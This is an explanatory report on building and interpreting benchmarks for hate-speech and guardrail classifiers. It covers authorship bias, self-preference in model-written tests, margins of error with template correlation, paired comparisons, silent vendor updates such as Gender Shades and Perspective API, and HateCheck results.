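
| Batch | Writers | Instructions | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original authors | Public datasets | 90% |
| B | New groups | Public datasets | 80% |
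| C | New groups | Young's | 45% |
| D | Young | Young's | 35% |

The total 55-point gap then has three parts. The 10 points between A and B would suggest training on the public prompts. The 35 points between B and C come from the type of prompt, since the writers are the same. The 10 points between C and D come from the difference between Young and the other writers.

The first comparison is the least certain, because A and B also have different writers. Testers could check it with a guardrail released before the public prompts. That guardrail can't have been trained on them, so if it shows the same gap between A and B, something other than training on those prompts must be the cause.

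The experiment by Geva and colleagues suggests another test. Because all ten guardrails are openly available, researchers could train one on some of Young's prompts, then test it on batch C and on the rest of Young's prompts. If it improves on batch C, its earlier training included too few prompts of that type. If it improves only on Young's remaining prompts, it has mostly learned one author's habits.

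### Tests written by language models

When a language model writes a test, its own tendencies can affect thousands of examples. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied models that both wrote test inputs and graded the answers, mainly in machine translation. Each model's bias toward itself was strong enough that it ranked itself first, contrary to the other models' ranking.

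Both the writing and the grading contributed to this bias, which was greater when a model did both. Asking for varied texts did not solve the problem, because each model still wrote in its own recognisable style. When Xu and colleagues made the source texts more diverse, by a measure they had developed, the bias shrank but did not disappear. They found the same pattern in open-ended chatbot tasks.

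*Silencer* (2025) reports that benchmarks written by models for mathematics and language understanding also favour the models that wrote them. It treats the questions and the labels as separate sources of bias. Labels introduce bias because a model that writes the gold labels can record its own mistakes as correct answers.

Suppose a language model labels 100 comments as hateful or acceptable and gets 10 wrong. Two guardrails tested against these labels also get 10 wrong each, so both are really 90% accurate. Guardrail A, built on the same model, makes 8 of its mistakes on comments that are also mislabeled. It disagrees with the labels on only four comments (two where it alone is wrong and two where only the label is wrong), so it scores 96%. Guardrail B, built on an unrelated model, shares only one mistake with the labels, so it disagrees with them on 18 comments and scores 82%.

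The effect can also go the other way. *Silencer* found that some models tended to score too low on model-written benchmarks. In the Japanese medical benchmark in the previous section, Claude models did worse on conversations written by a Claude model. A model that writes attacks might be good at finding weaknesses that related models share, though nobody has shown that this was the reason. These studies did not test guardrail classifiers, so it is hard to predict which way the bias would go for them. A builder who uses several models to write the examples can at least check whether each guardrail's score depends on which model wrote them.

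### What insiders can contribute

Excluding everyone who knows the tool would be a mistake, because a vendor can see what people actually try on its platform. The texts behind the Yuvion test came from such cases, and the team built the test partly because public datasets cover rare risks and new forms of disguise poorly. Researchers without access to the platform might never think of some of these cases.

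There is also evidence that writers who work against a model find problems that matter beyond that model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* trained models on the sentences from each group of workers and tested them on 979 sentences that researchers had written without a model. After 20 rounds, training on examples written against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on examples written without one. A different type of model, which played no part in the writing, also gained the most from these examples (85.8% accuracy compared with 83.1%).

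For the first four rounds, ordinary examples worked better than those written against the updated model. The latter also cost about twice as much each and gave no clear advantage on standard datasets about other passages. Still, the weaknesses that these writers found were evidently not unique to one model.

Independence can also limit which classifiers an author can test. Young left out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation tool because their terms restrict adversarial testing. A vendor's own staff don't face this restriction, so testing a commercial tool may require their help.

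### Reducing authorship bias

**Independent labelling.** Examples should be labelled by people who did not write them and who cannot see the writer's label or the classifier's output. For the researchers' test set in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, the team collected 15 labels from crowd workers for each of 1,000 sentences and removed the 21 sentences on which nine or fewer workers chose the expected answer. They then measured human accuracy (93.2%) with five new labels per sentence, because reusing the labels that had decided which sentences stayed would have inflated the figure. Builders can also pay writers for every clearly labelled example, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. This removes the incentive to choose labels that contradict the classifier, but will probably produce fewer difficult examples.

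Three members of the same team wrote 680 of the 1,000 sentences, and five outside researchers wrote the other 320. This is better than relying on the team alone, although all eight were specialists in the field. Someone building a test set for a moderation filter could give the same instructions to the vendor's staff, outside researchers and members of the groups that hateful comments target. Geva and colleagues also recommend that nobody write for both the training set and the test set, so a vendor could have different employees write each.

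**Scores for each author.** Suppose four people write 200 hateful comments to test the invented filter:

| Author | Comments | Missed by the filter | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 70 | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 200 | 82 | 41% |

The overall miss rate of 41% mostly reflects the first author's comments. Weighting each author equally gives an average of 27.5%. Neither figure is the filter's miss rate on ordinary comments, but the full table shows how much the overall rate depends on one author.

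The first author might be biased against the filter or might be better at finding its weaknesses. To find out which, the builder could ask the other three authors to write more comments of the kinds the first author used. If the filter misses about half of those too, the weakness is real and the other three had overlooked it.

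## How many examples each kind of benchmark needs

Suppose a moderation filter can't handle a certain kind of hateful comment, and this kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of the comments on a website. The chance that a random sample of *n* comments contains none of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

A sample of 10,000 ordinary comments still has a 37% chance of containing none of the troublesome kind. A tester would have to collect and label about 30,000 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = 29,956) for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the filter missed only half of the troublesome comments, the tester would need about 60,000 for the same chance of seeing a miss.

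A tester who already suspects the weakness can write 30 such comments in an afternoon. Even if the filter misses only 10% of comments of that kind, the chance that it misses at least one of the 30 is 96% (1 − 0.9^30). This is the best argument for targeted benchmarks, although they only help with weaknesses that somebody has thought of.

### Why targeted sets are usually small

Good examples and labels are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. Even short sentences take a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 sentences for HateCheck and had five people check each one, which comes to about 19,500 judgements. Young wrote 145 new prompts but could take another 1,300 from public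 datasets.

Limited access to the classifier also keeps these sets small. A program that alters a text until the classifier's label changes may need many attempts. If a paid service accepts one request per second and each text takes 100 attempts, 1,000 texts will take about 28 hours, and the tester will pay for 100,000 requests.

Automatic alteration produces much larger sets when the builder can use a local classifier instead, as Zhu and colleagues did to obtain their 264,672 texts. Handwritten sets can also be large if someone pays for enough writers. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes Multilingual HateCheck, for which native speakers wrote 36,582 cases in ten languages. But those cases cover 34 abilities, so a score for one ability in one language is based on only about 108 cases.

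### Margins of error

If the items are an independent random sample from some larger population, the 95% margin of error for a failure rate *p* is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Items | 95% margin at a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

A builder needs a hundred times as many items to cut the margin of error to a tenth. Only items relevant to the rate being measured count toward *n*, so for a false negative rate, *n* is the number of harmful items, no matter how many harmless ones the benchmark also contains.

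Scores for small categories are very imprecise. If a tool fails on five of ten items, the exact 95% interval for its true failure rate on such items runs from 19% to 81%. At a true rate of 19%, five or more failures in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and at 81%, five or fewer would be equally unlikely.

HateCheck has 30 sentences that use non-hateful homonyms of slurs, such as "I had this queer feeling we were being watched". Perspective classified 19 of them correctly (63.3%), and the two research models classified 20 and 21 correctly. The exact 95% confidence interval for Perspective is about 44% to 80%, so these scores are almost no evidence of which of the three is more accurate on such sentences. Testing many categories also makes it more likely that some results are misleading by chance. If the 29 tests in HateCheck were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at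 least one of their 95% intervals missed the true rate.

When a tool makes no errors at all, the formula above gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. The tester can instead ask which failure rate would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The calculation for the rare weakness can also be run in reverse, to give an upper limit on the failure rate of a filter that made no errors. A filter that classifies 30 items correctly could still be failing on 10% of such items, and one that classifies 1,000 correctly could be failing on 0.3%. Perspective correctly classified all 133 of HateCheck's direct threats, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% if the sentences are independent, though they probably aren't.

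### Many items from few templates

When a builder fills one template with different words, the results tend to resemble each other. A filter that misses "I can't stand [group]" for one group will probably miss it for others. The strength of this resemblance is the within-template correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if sentences from the same template are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With *m* sentences per template,

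effective number of items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

To find the effective sample size, survey statisticians divide the number of examples by the design effect. For 50 templates filled 20 ways, with a correlation of 0.3 between sentences from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 sentences therefore carry about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the margin of error at a 50% failure rate is 8.0 percentage points instead of 3.1.

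| Templates | Sentences from each | Total sentences | Effective number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Filling the same 50 templates ten times as often hardly helps, because the effective number of sentences can never exceed 50/0.3, or about 167. Writing 50 more templates helps much more, even if the total number of sentences stays the same.

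A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors (about half the 95% margin) for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 points after grouping the versions of each question. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

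The correlation can also be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on one small model's answers to school mathematics problems that come from templates, and the correlation was about 0.74. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time.

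The simple formula predicted that using ten templates would multiply the spread by 2.8, but the actual factor on held-out problems was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Qiu's collection was small enough that two draws of 100 templates shared many of them, so their scores varied less than expected. After Qiu corrected for this overlap, the prediction was almost exact. The uncorrected formula is therefore only a rough guide when a builder samples from a small collection.

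HateCheck's 133 direct threats probably come from 19 templates, since the suite covers seven groups and 19 × 7 = 133. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the threats would count as about 48 independent items, and the upper limit on Perspective's failure rate would rise from 2.3% to about 6%. If each template always passed or failed as a whole, the limit would be about 15%. Perspective passed all 133 sentences, so we can't tell from its results whether failures come in groups, or which of these limits is more accurate.

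Even when there are failures, a few templates are not enough for a reliable estimate. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, but with ten templates these contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from other problems and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised this to about 93%. A builder can estimate the correlation from earlier tests of the same tool, but Qiu warns that one model's correlation may not apply to another.

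When a guardrail's verdicts vary between runs, repeating each item reduces the noise within that item but not the uncertainty from the choice of items, so repeated runs don't count as new items either. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

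### Comparing two tools on the same items

Two tools can differ in accuracy even when their confidence intervals overlap. On HateCheck's 30 examples with harmless homonyms of slurs, the commercial tool SiftNinja got 10 right and Perspective got 19. Their intervals overlap, but an interval for the difference runs from roughly 5 to 50 percentage points and excludes zero.

A tester who has both tools' verdicts on every item can do better with a paired comparison. Suppose filters A and B read the same 1,000 hateful comments:

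| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| A misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

B misses 2.5 percentage points more than A. If the tester used only the totals, as though each filter had read different comments, the margin would be 2.8 points and the difference could be zero. But the filters agree on 935 of the comments, and these have no effect on the difference. The paired standard error depends on the other 65:

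√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(45 + 20 − 25²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.8 points

Here *b* is the number of comments that only A caught, and *c* is the number that only B caught. The margin is now 1.6 points, so the interval runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points and A is probably better on comments like these. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty because it needs no new data. If the comments come from templates, the tester must still allow for the groups, this time using the differences between the two tools.

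The same reasoning tells a builder how many items to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent items must be about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *d* is the share of items on which the tools disagree. With the 6.5% disagreement above, a difference of 2.5 points takes about 810 hateful comments and a difference of 1 point about 5,100. Few handwritten sets are large enough to separate two good classifiers.

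In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000. The calculation has a small error, because its stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference between the models, not 1/9, so the answer should be about 727. But the example also assumes fractional scores without random noise, and yes-or-no verdicts can require more questions.

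Leaderboards make many such comparisons at once. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of models. It found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Where the guidance on error bars differs

Miller recommends that testers report a standard error with every score, account for groups of related questions, reduce noise within questions, compare models question by question, and calculate in advance how many questions they need. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend error bars that account for grouped questions and paired comparisons, but they disagree with Miller about how to calculate the intervals for small tests.

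Miller and the margin formula above both rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows roughly a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula that adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true rates as equally likely and then updates on the test results. They consider the exact interval safe but wider than necessary.

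| Failures | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for 50 failures in 100 items, but it matters a lot when there are only a handful of items or the failure rate is near zero. A good classifier will often have a failure rate near zero on a functional test, so the Wilson interval is the safer default there. It takes no extra work and gives nearly the same answer on large sets.

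For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. They simulated the data under the method's own assumptions, which gave it an advantage. In further simulations with different true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. Both papers imply that a tester should count independent groups before trusting a narrow margin. For a benchmark made from a few templates, the number of groups will usually matter more than the choice between the papers' formulas.

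### More examples of the wrong mixture

All these margins describe uncertainty about the population that the items represent. The invented filter misses 20% of the hateful comments on its own site but 40% of those in the sample with mostly veiled insults. The typical error in a sample's estimate of the site's rate combines the bias from the mixture with the standard error:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

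| Sample of hateful comments | Expected miss rate | 95% margin | Typical error for the site's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from the site | 20% | 7.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 with mostly veiled insults | 40% | 9.6 points | 20.6 points |
| 10,000 with mostly veiled insults | 40% | 1.0 point | 20.0 points |

The 10,000 comments can be used to measure a miss rate precisely, but their mixture differs from the site's. A random sample of 100 comments from the site estimates the site's own miss rate about five times as accurately.

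Qiu found a smaller bias of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Choosing projects with equal probability, regardless of size, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full test. Weighting the results by task difficulty removed most of this bias. Neither weighting nor adding comments can remove most of the bias from a benchmark that contains only a filter's own failures.

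## Testing a product that changes

The calculations so far assume that the tool doesn't change. A researcher testing an openly available guardrail can ensure this by keeping a copy of the model. Someone testing a commercial service can't, because the model runs on the vendor's computers and outsiders see only its inputs and outputs. The vendor can replace the model or move the threshold at any time without telling anyone. It can also train the next version on the failures listed in a published report.

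An updated version of a classifier should be treated as a different tool when interpreting benchmark scores. Suppose the invented moderation filter misclassifies 80 of 1,000 comments and a tester publishes those 80 as a benchmark. The vendor then retrains the filter on roughly the same data. The new version also makes 80 mistakes, but only 50 of them are the same. Its benchmark score rises from 0% to 37.5%, while its accuracy on the 1,000 comments stays at 92%. The vendor could truthfully announce that it had fixed more than a third of the published failures, but the filter also makes 30 new mistakes that aren't in the benchmark.

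### Noticing an update from outside

An outside tester can detect many updates by sending the service the same control texts at regular intervals. With 50 randomly chosen texts, the tester has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one changed verdict if an update changes one verdict in ten, but only about a 40% chance if it changes one in a hundred. A 95% chance of detecting the smaller update requires about 300 texts.

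Testers can learn more about a change from scores than from verdicts. If a comment's score moves from 0.71 to 0.64, the model has changed even though the filter still flags the comment. If the scores stay the same but some verdicts change, the vendor has probably moved the threshold. A tester who receives only verdicts can't tell these two changes apart. If a guardrail's answers vary between runs, the tester first has to measure how much they vary when nothing has changed.

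### Gender Shades

The best-known test of a commercial classifier before and after an update involved services that label a face as female or male. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these services in April and May 2017: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii.

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that existing face datasets hid a weakness. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations towards either end of the skin colour range. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. Darker-skinned women made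 up 21.3% of the new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

| Service | Error rate, everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" or "male" verdicts that were wrong. The published numbers fit together better if they are the share of people in each group whom the service misclassified.)

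The overall error rate depends on the mix of groups in the test set, as it did with open and veiled insults. If IBM's service kept its error rate for each group on IJB-A, its overall error rate would be about 5.1%, less than half the 12.1% in the table. Few people would guess from 5.1% that the service misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with lighter and darker skin. On these portraits, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the rates on the full set.

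Nobody used the services' answers to choose the portraits, so the portrait set is closer to a functional test than to a set of known failures. The selection effect in the 80-comment example therefore can't explain a rise in the score after an update.

### The re-test of August 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii after about 190. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested services that the first study had not covered, from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face recognition company.

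| Service | In the 2017 test? | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Error rate for darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no | – | 31.4% |

The overall error rates of the three named services fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Kairos and Amazon had overall error rates of 6.6% and 8.7%, close to those of Microsoft and Face++ a year earlier.

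With roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the set, chance can't explain improvements of 18 to 30 points. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the publicity, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, which differ in size and resources, and the two groups overlap more than their averages suggest. IBM's 5.5-point lead over Kairos is within the margin of error, which is about 6.7 points for two separate samples of this size, though comparing the results face by face might show a real difference. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that it prompted the updates.

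#### A repair or a fit to the portraits

The companies may have repaired the weakness or only produced models that do well on these particular portraits. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the image set to the public or to any company before the re-test, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But the 2018 paper named the six parliaments, whose websites were public, so a company could have rebuilt most of the set in a few days.

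A milder kind of fit to the benchmark seems more plausible. A company that learned of its errors on official portraits might collect more official portraits of darker-skinned people and train on those. Its service would then improve on politicians it had never seen, since their portraits are also well lit and front-facing, but perhaps not on snapshots taken in a dim room. The published results are consistent with both this limited improvement and a thorough repair.

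A tester could distinguish the explanations with two more sets of photographs: official portraits from other parliaments, and ordinary snapshots of other people. Suppose that before its update, a service misclassified 20% of darker-skinned women in both sets of portraits and 25% in the snapshots. The invented error rates below show what the tester should expect after the update.

| What the vendor's update did | Original portraits | Portraits from other parliaments | Snapshots |
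|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the faces in the set | 2% | 20% | 25% |
| Learned official portraits | 2% | 3% | 25% |
| Repaired the weakness | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The tester has to collect and score all three sets before the first results are published, because nobody can test the old version on the snapshots once the vendor replaces it. Raji and Buolamwini could have run this comparison in August 2018 only if someone had prepared for it in 2017 or the companies had kept the old versions available.

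### Silent changes to Perspective

The companies in the *Gender Shades* study announced their updates, but Jigsaw often did not announce changes to Perspective, which many researchers were using to measure other systems. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them it was mainly a classifier being evaluated, and in 61 it helped to evaluate language models, usually by scoring the toxicity of their output.

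*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how the silent updates had affected such results. It started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Testers give a language model the prompts and have Perspective score what it writes. Perspective had scored the original sentences by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues used it to rescore the same texts in February 2023, the number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%). About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

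Part of the fall could come from how the collection was built. Its builders took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, so they chose some sentences because the 2020 version scored them highly. Some of those scores were high because that version overrated the sentences, and almost any retrained version would score them lower. By 2023 only 5,228 sentences were left in the top quarter. The 80-comment example shows the same effect with errors instead of high scores.

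But the updates also changed results on texts that nobody had selected by score. HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford researchers, had stored the output of 37 language models along with Perspective's scores. HELM scored each model when adding it, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, mostly by small amounts, and this produced 24 changes in rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places to 34th even though its score stayed the same.

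These comparisons don't show whether Perspective got better. Pozzobon and colleagues compared its old scores with its new ones, not with human judgements, so the lower scores could mean fewer false alarms, more missed abuse, or both. They found that scores from different dates don't belong in one ranking. Jigsaw ran an online group for announcements but told users it could not notify them of every model update.

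Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones, and to treat results as outdated if the texts are no longer available. They suggest that a continuing benchmark such as HELM keep a control set, rescore it whenever a new model is added, and rescore all earlier models if the control results have changed.

### When the service closes

None of this will be possible for Perspective after it closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February and offers customers no direct help moving to another tool.

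Testers can go on running other tools on a benchmark built against Perspective, because its texts and gold labels will remain. They won't be able to check whether Perspective still makes the same errors, and they can work out its error rate on the pool that the examples came from only if the builder saved its scores for the whole pool. The set will also continue to favour tools whose mistakes differ from Perspective's. Measuring that advantage on new comments would require Perspective's verdicts on them, which nobody will be able to get.

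Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, including items it handled correctly, so others can still calculate its error rates at any threshold on the labelled datasets. The release contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, some of which may disappear from the platforms that host them. The scores were also collected late, and Jigsaw kept no earlier versions available to users, so researchers can't use them to confirm what Perspective did in 2020, when HateCheck tested it. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves.

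### A new test for each version

If the tool keeps changing, the test can change with it. This is called dynamic benchmarking, and an early example is *Adversarial NLI*, which has three rounds, each written against a stronger model. Dynabench, a web platform presented in 2021, was meant to let such rounds continue indefinitely so that tests would not become outdated. Models often get nearly perfect scores on a fixed test while people can still easily find inputs the models get wrong.

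The main objection is that scores from different rounds can't be compared. Suppose three successive versions of a filter classify the same 1,000 comments, and each round's test set contains the comments that round's version misclassified.

| Version | Accuracy on all 1,000 comments | Round 1 set (80 comments) | Round 2 set (60 comments) | Round 3 set (40 comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0% | not available | not available |
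| 2 | 94% | 62.5% | 0% | not available |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 66.7% | 0% |

(Versions 1 and 2 share 30 errors, versions 1 and 3 share 20, and versions 2 and 3 share 20.)

Accuracy on all the comments rose by four points, but each version scores 0% in its own round, so someone who followed only the current results would miss the improvement. Someone who followed only the first set would overestimate it, because the score on that set rose from 0% to 75%.

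Researchers who own their models can fill in the missing cells by running old models on new sets. The results don't measure accuracy on ordinary comments, but they show whether the later sets are harder for every version or just for the one they were built against. With a commercial service, the old versions are gone by the time the new set exists, so the tester can get a comparable series only by running each version, while it is available, on the same unselected sample of comments. In the example, the versions score 92%, 94% and 96% on that sample, and the rounds show which mistakes remain.

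According to Hartmann and colleagues, Dynabench's first owner, Meta, transferred it in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that maintains shared benchmarks. They contrast this with Jigsaw's decision to close Perspective without a successor.

### What to record

A report on a deployed classifier should give enough detail for a reader to tell, a year later, whether the findings still apply. At a minimum it needs:

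- The version of the tool. Some vendors don't provide one. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, has the alias "omni-moderation-latest", and as Hartmann and colleagues note, the model behind that name may change. The report should then say that the version is unknown, and give the results for a control set from the first and last day of testing.
- The date of each query. A publication date can be months later, and a test that ran for several weeks may have covered an update.
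- The threshold, including what happens to a score that equals it. The paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts counted a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code didn't.
- The settings, and anything the service did to the input. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention. A tester who hid an insult in the second page of a long comment would have recorded a failure to understand it, when the model had never received it.
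- The raw output for every item, including those that the tool got right and those for which it gave no verdict. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only verdicts with a confidence above 99%. With the raw scores, readers could have calculated both figures themselves.

The benchmark also needs a version number, because its builders may correct labels or remove items. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, contributors raise a task's version number whenever they make a change that affects comparisons, and record the date and reason.

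### Items to hold back

The builder should also keep some examples unpublished. Suppose the builder has 200 confirmed failures, publishes a random 100 and holds back the rest. After an update, the filter gets 95 of the published comments right and 40 of the unpublished ones. The 55-point difference is evidence that the vendor trained on the published comments, or on something very like them. If the builder had published everything, the filter might have scored 95% on the whole set, and the vendor could have claimed an almost complete repair.

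Even the 40% may overstate the improvement, because retraining alone makes some old failures disappear. The tester therefore also needs to run the new version on a random sample of ordinary comments to see whether it makes new mistakes.

If the examples come from templates, the tester should hold back whole templates. Otherwise, a vendor that trains on the published sentences will probably also fix errors on held-back sentences from the same templates, which would look like a broader improvement.

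A tester can't easily keep examples secret from the company that runs the classifier. The tester had to send all 200 comments to the vendor's servers to find out that the filter failed on them, and the vendor may have stored them. The vendor doesn't have the gold labels and may not know which customer was running a test, so the risk is smaller than with a published set. A cautious tester can write a third batch of the same kind and send it only after the update. Those comments can't have influenced the new version, but there is no score from the old version to compare them with. Using both batches is more useful than using either alone, because if the new version does much better on the comments the vendor had already received than on the fresh ones, the vendor may have trained on its customers' traffic. The tester must first account for the fact that the old comments were selected because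 the filter failed on them and the fresh ones were not.

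## Combining targeted and general tests in one design

A tester can use both kinds of test to learn what a classifier gets wrong and how often. The classifier's failures suggest where to look for weaknesses, and examples chosen without looking at its answers show how large those weaknesses are.

### From known failures to functional tests

Röttger and colleagues based the suspected weaknesses they tested in HateCheck on failures other people had experienced. Published error analyses reported trouble with sentences such as "I don't hate trans people". The team also interviewed people who worked for 16 British, German and American organisations, and several of them mentioned that systems flag counter speech, in which someone quotes a hateful comment to object to it.

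The team left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones. Each harmless sentence is a slightly altered version of a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

The team generated 3,495 of the 3,901 sentences from templates and wrote the other 406 one by one. At least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label on all but 22 sentences. The team removed those 22 and, to keep the groups balanced, all other sentences made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

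The team tested Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja in January 2021. The table shows the share of sentences that each classified correctly.

| Sentences | Number | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless sentences | 1,165 | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 144 | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 81 | 28.4% | 18.5% |
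| Swearing without hate | 100 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Positive statements about a group | 189 | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate | 133 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 173 | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective flagged most of the counter speech, as the interviewees had suspected. The suspicion that both services flag harmless swearing was wrong. They rarely or never did, although someone who searched long enough would have found a few examples that Perspective flagged. Testers can learn which suspicions to drop by using a test that can come out either way.

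SiftNinja's 96.2% on negated hate is misleading because it also let through 91% of the hateful sentences. It hardly flagged anything except slurs, and it flagged those more often when they were reclaimed (81.5%) than when they were hateful (50.0%). Overall accuracy is also misleading here, because a program that flagged every sentence would score 68.8%, below Perspective's 76.6% but above both of the research models tested (63.2% and 60.2%).

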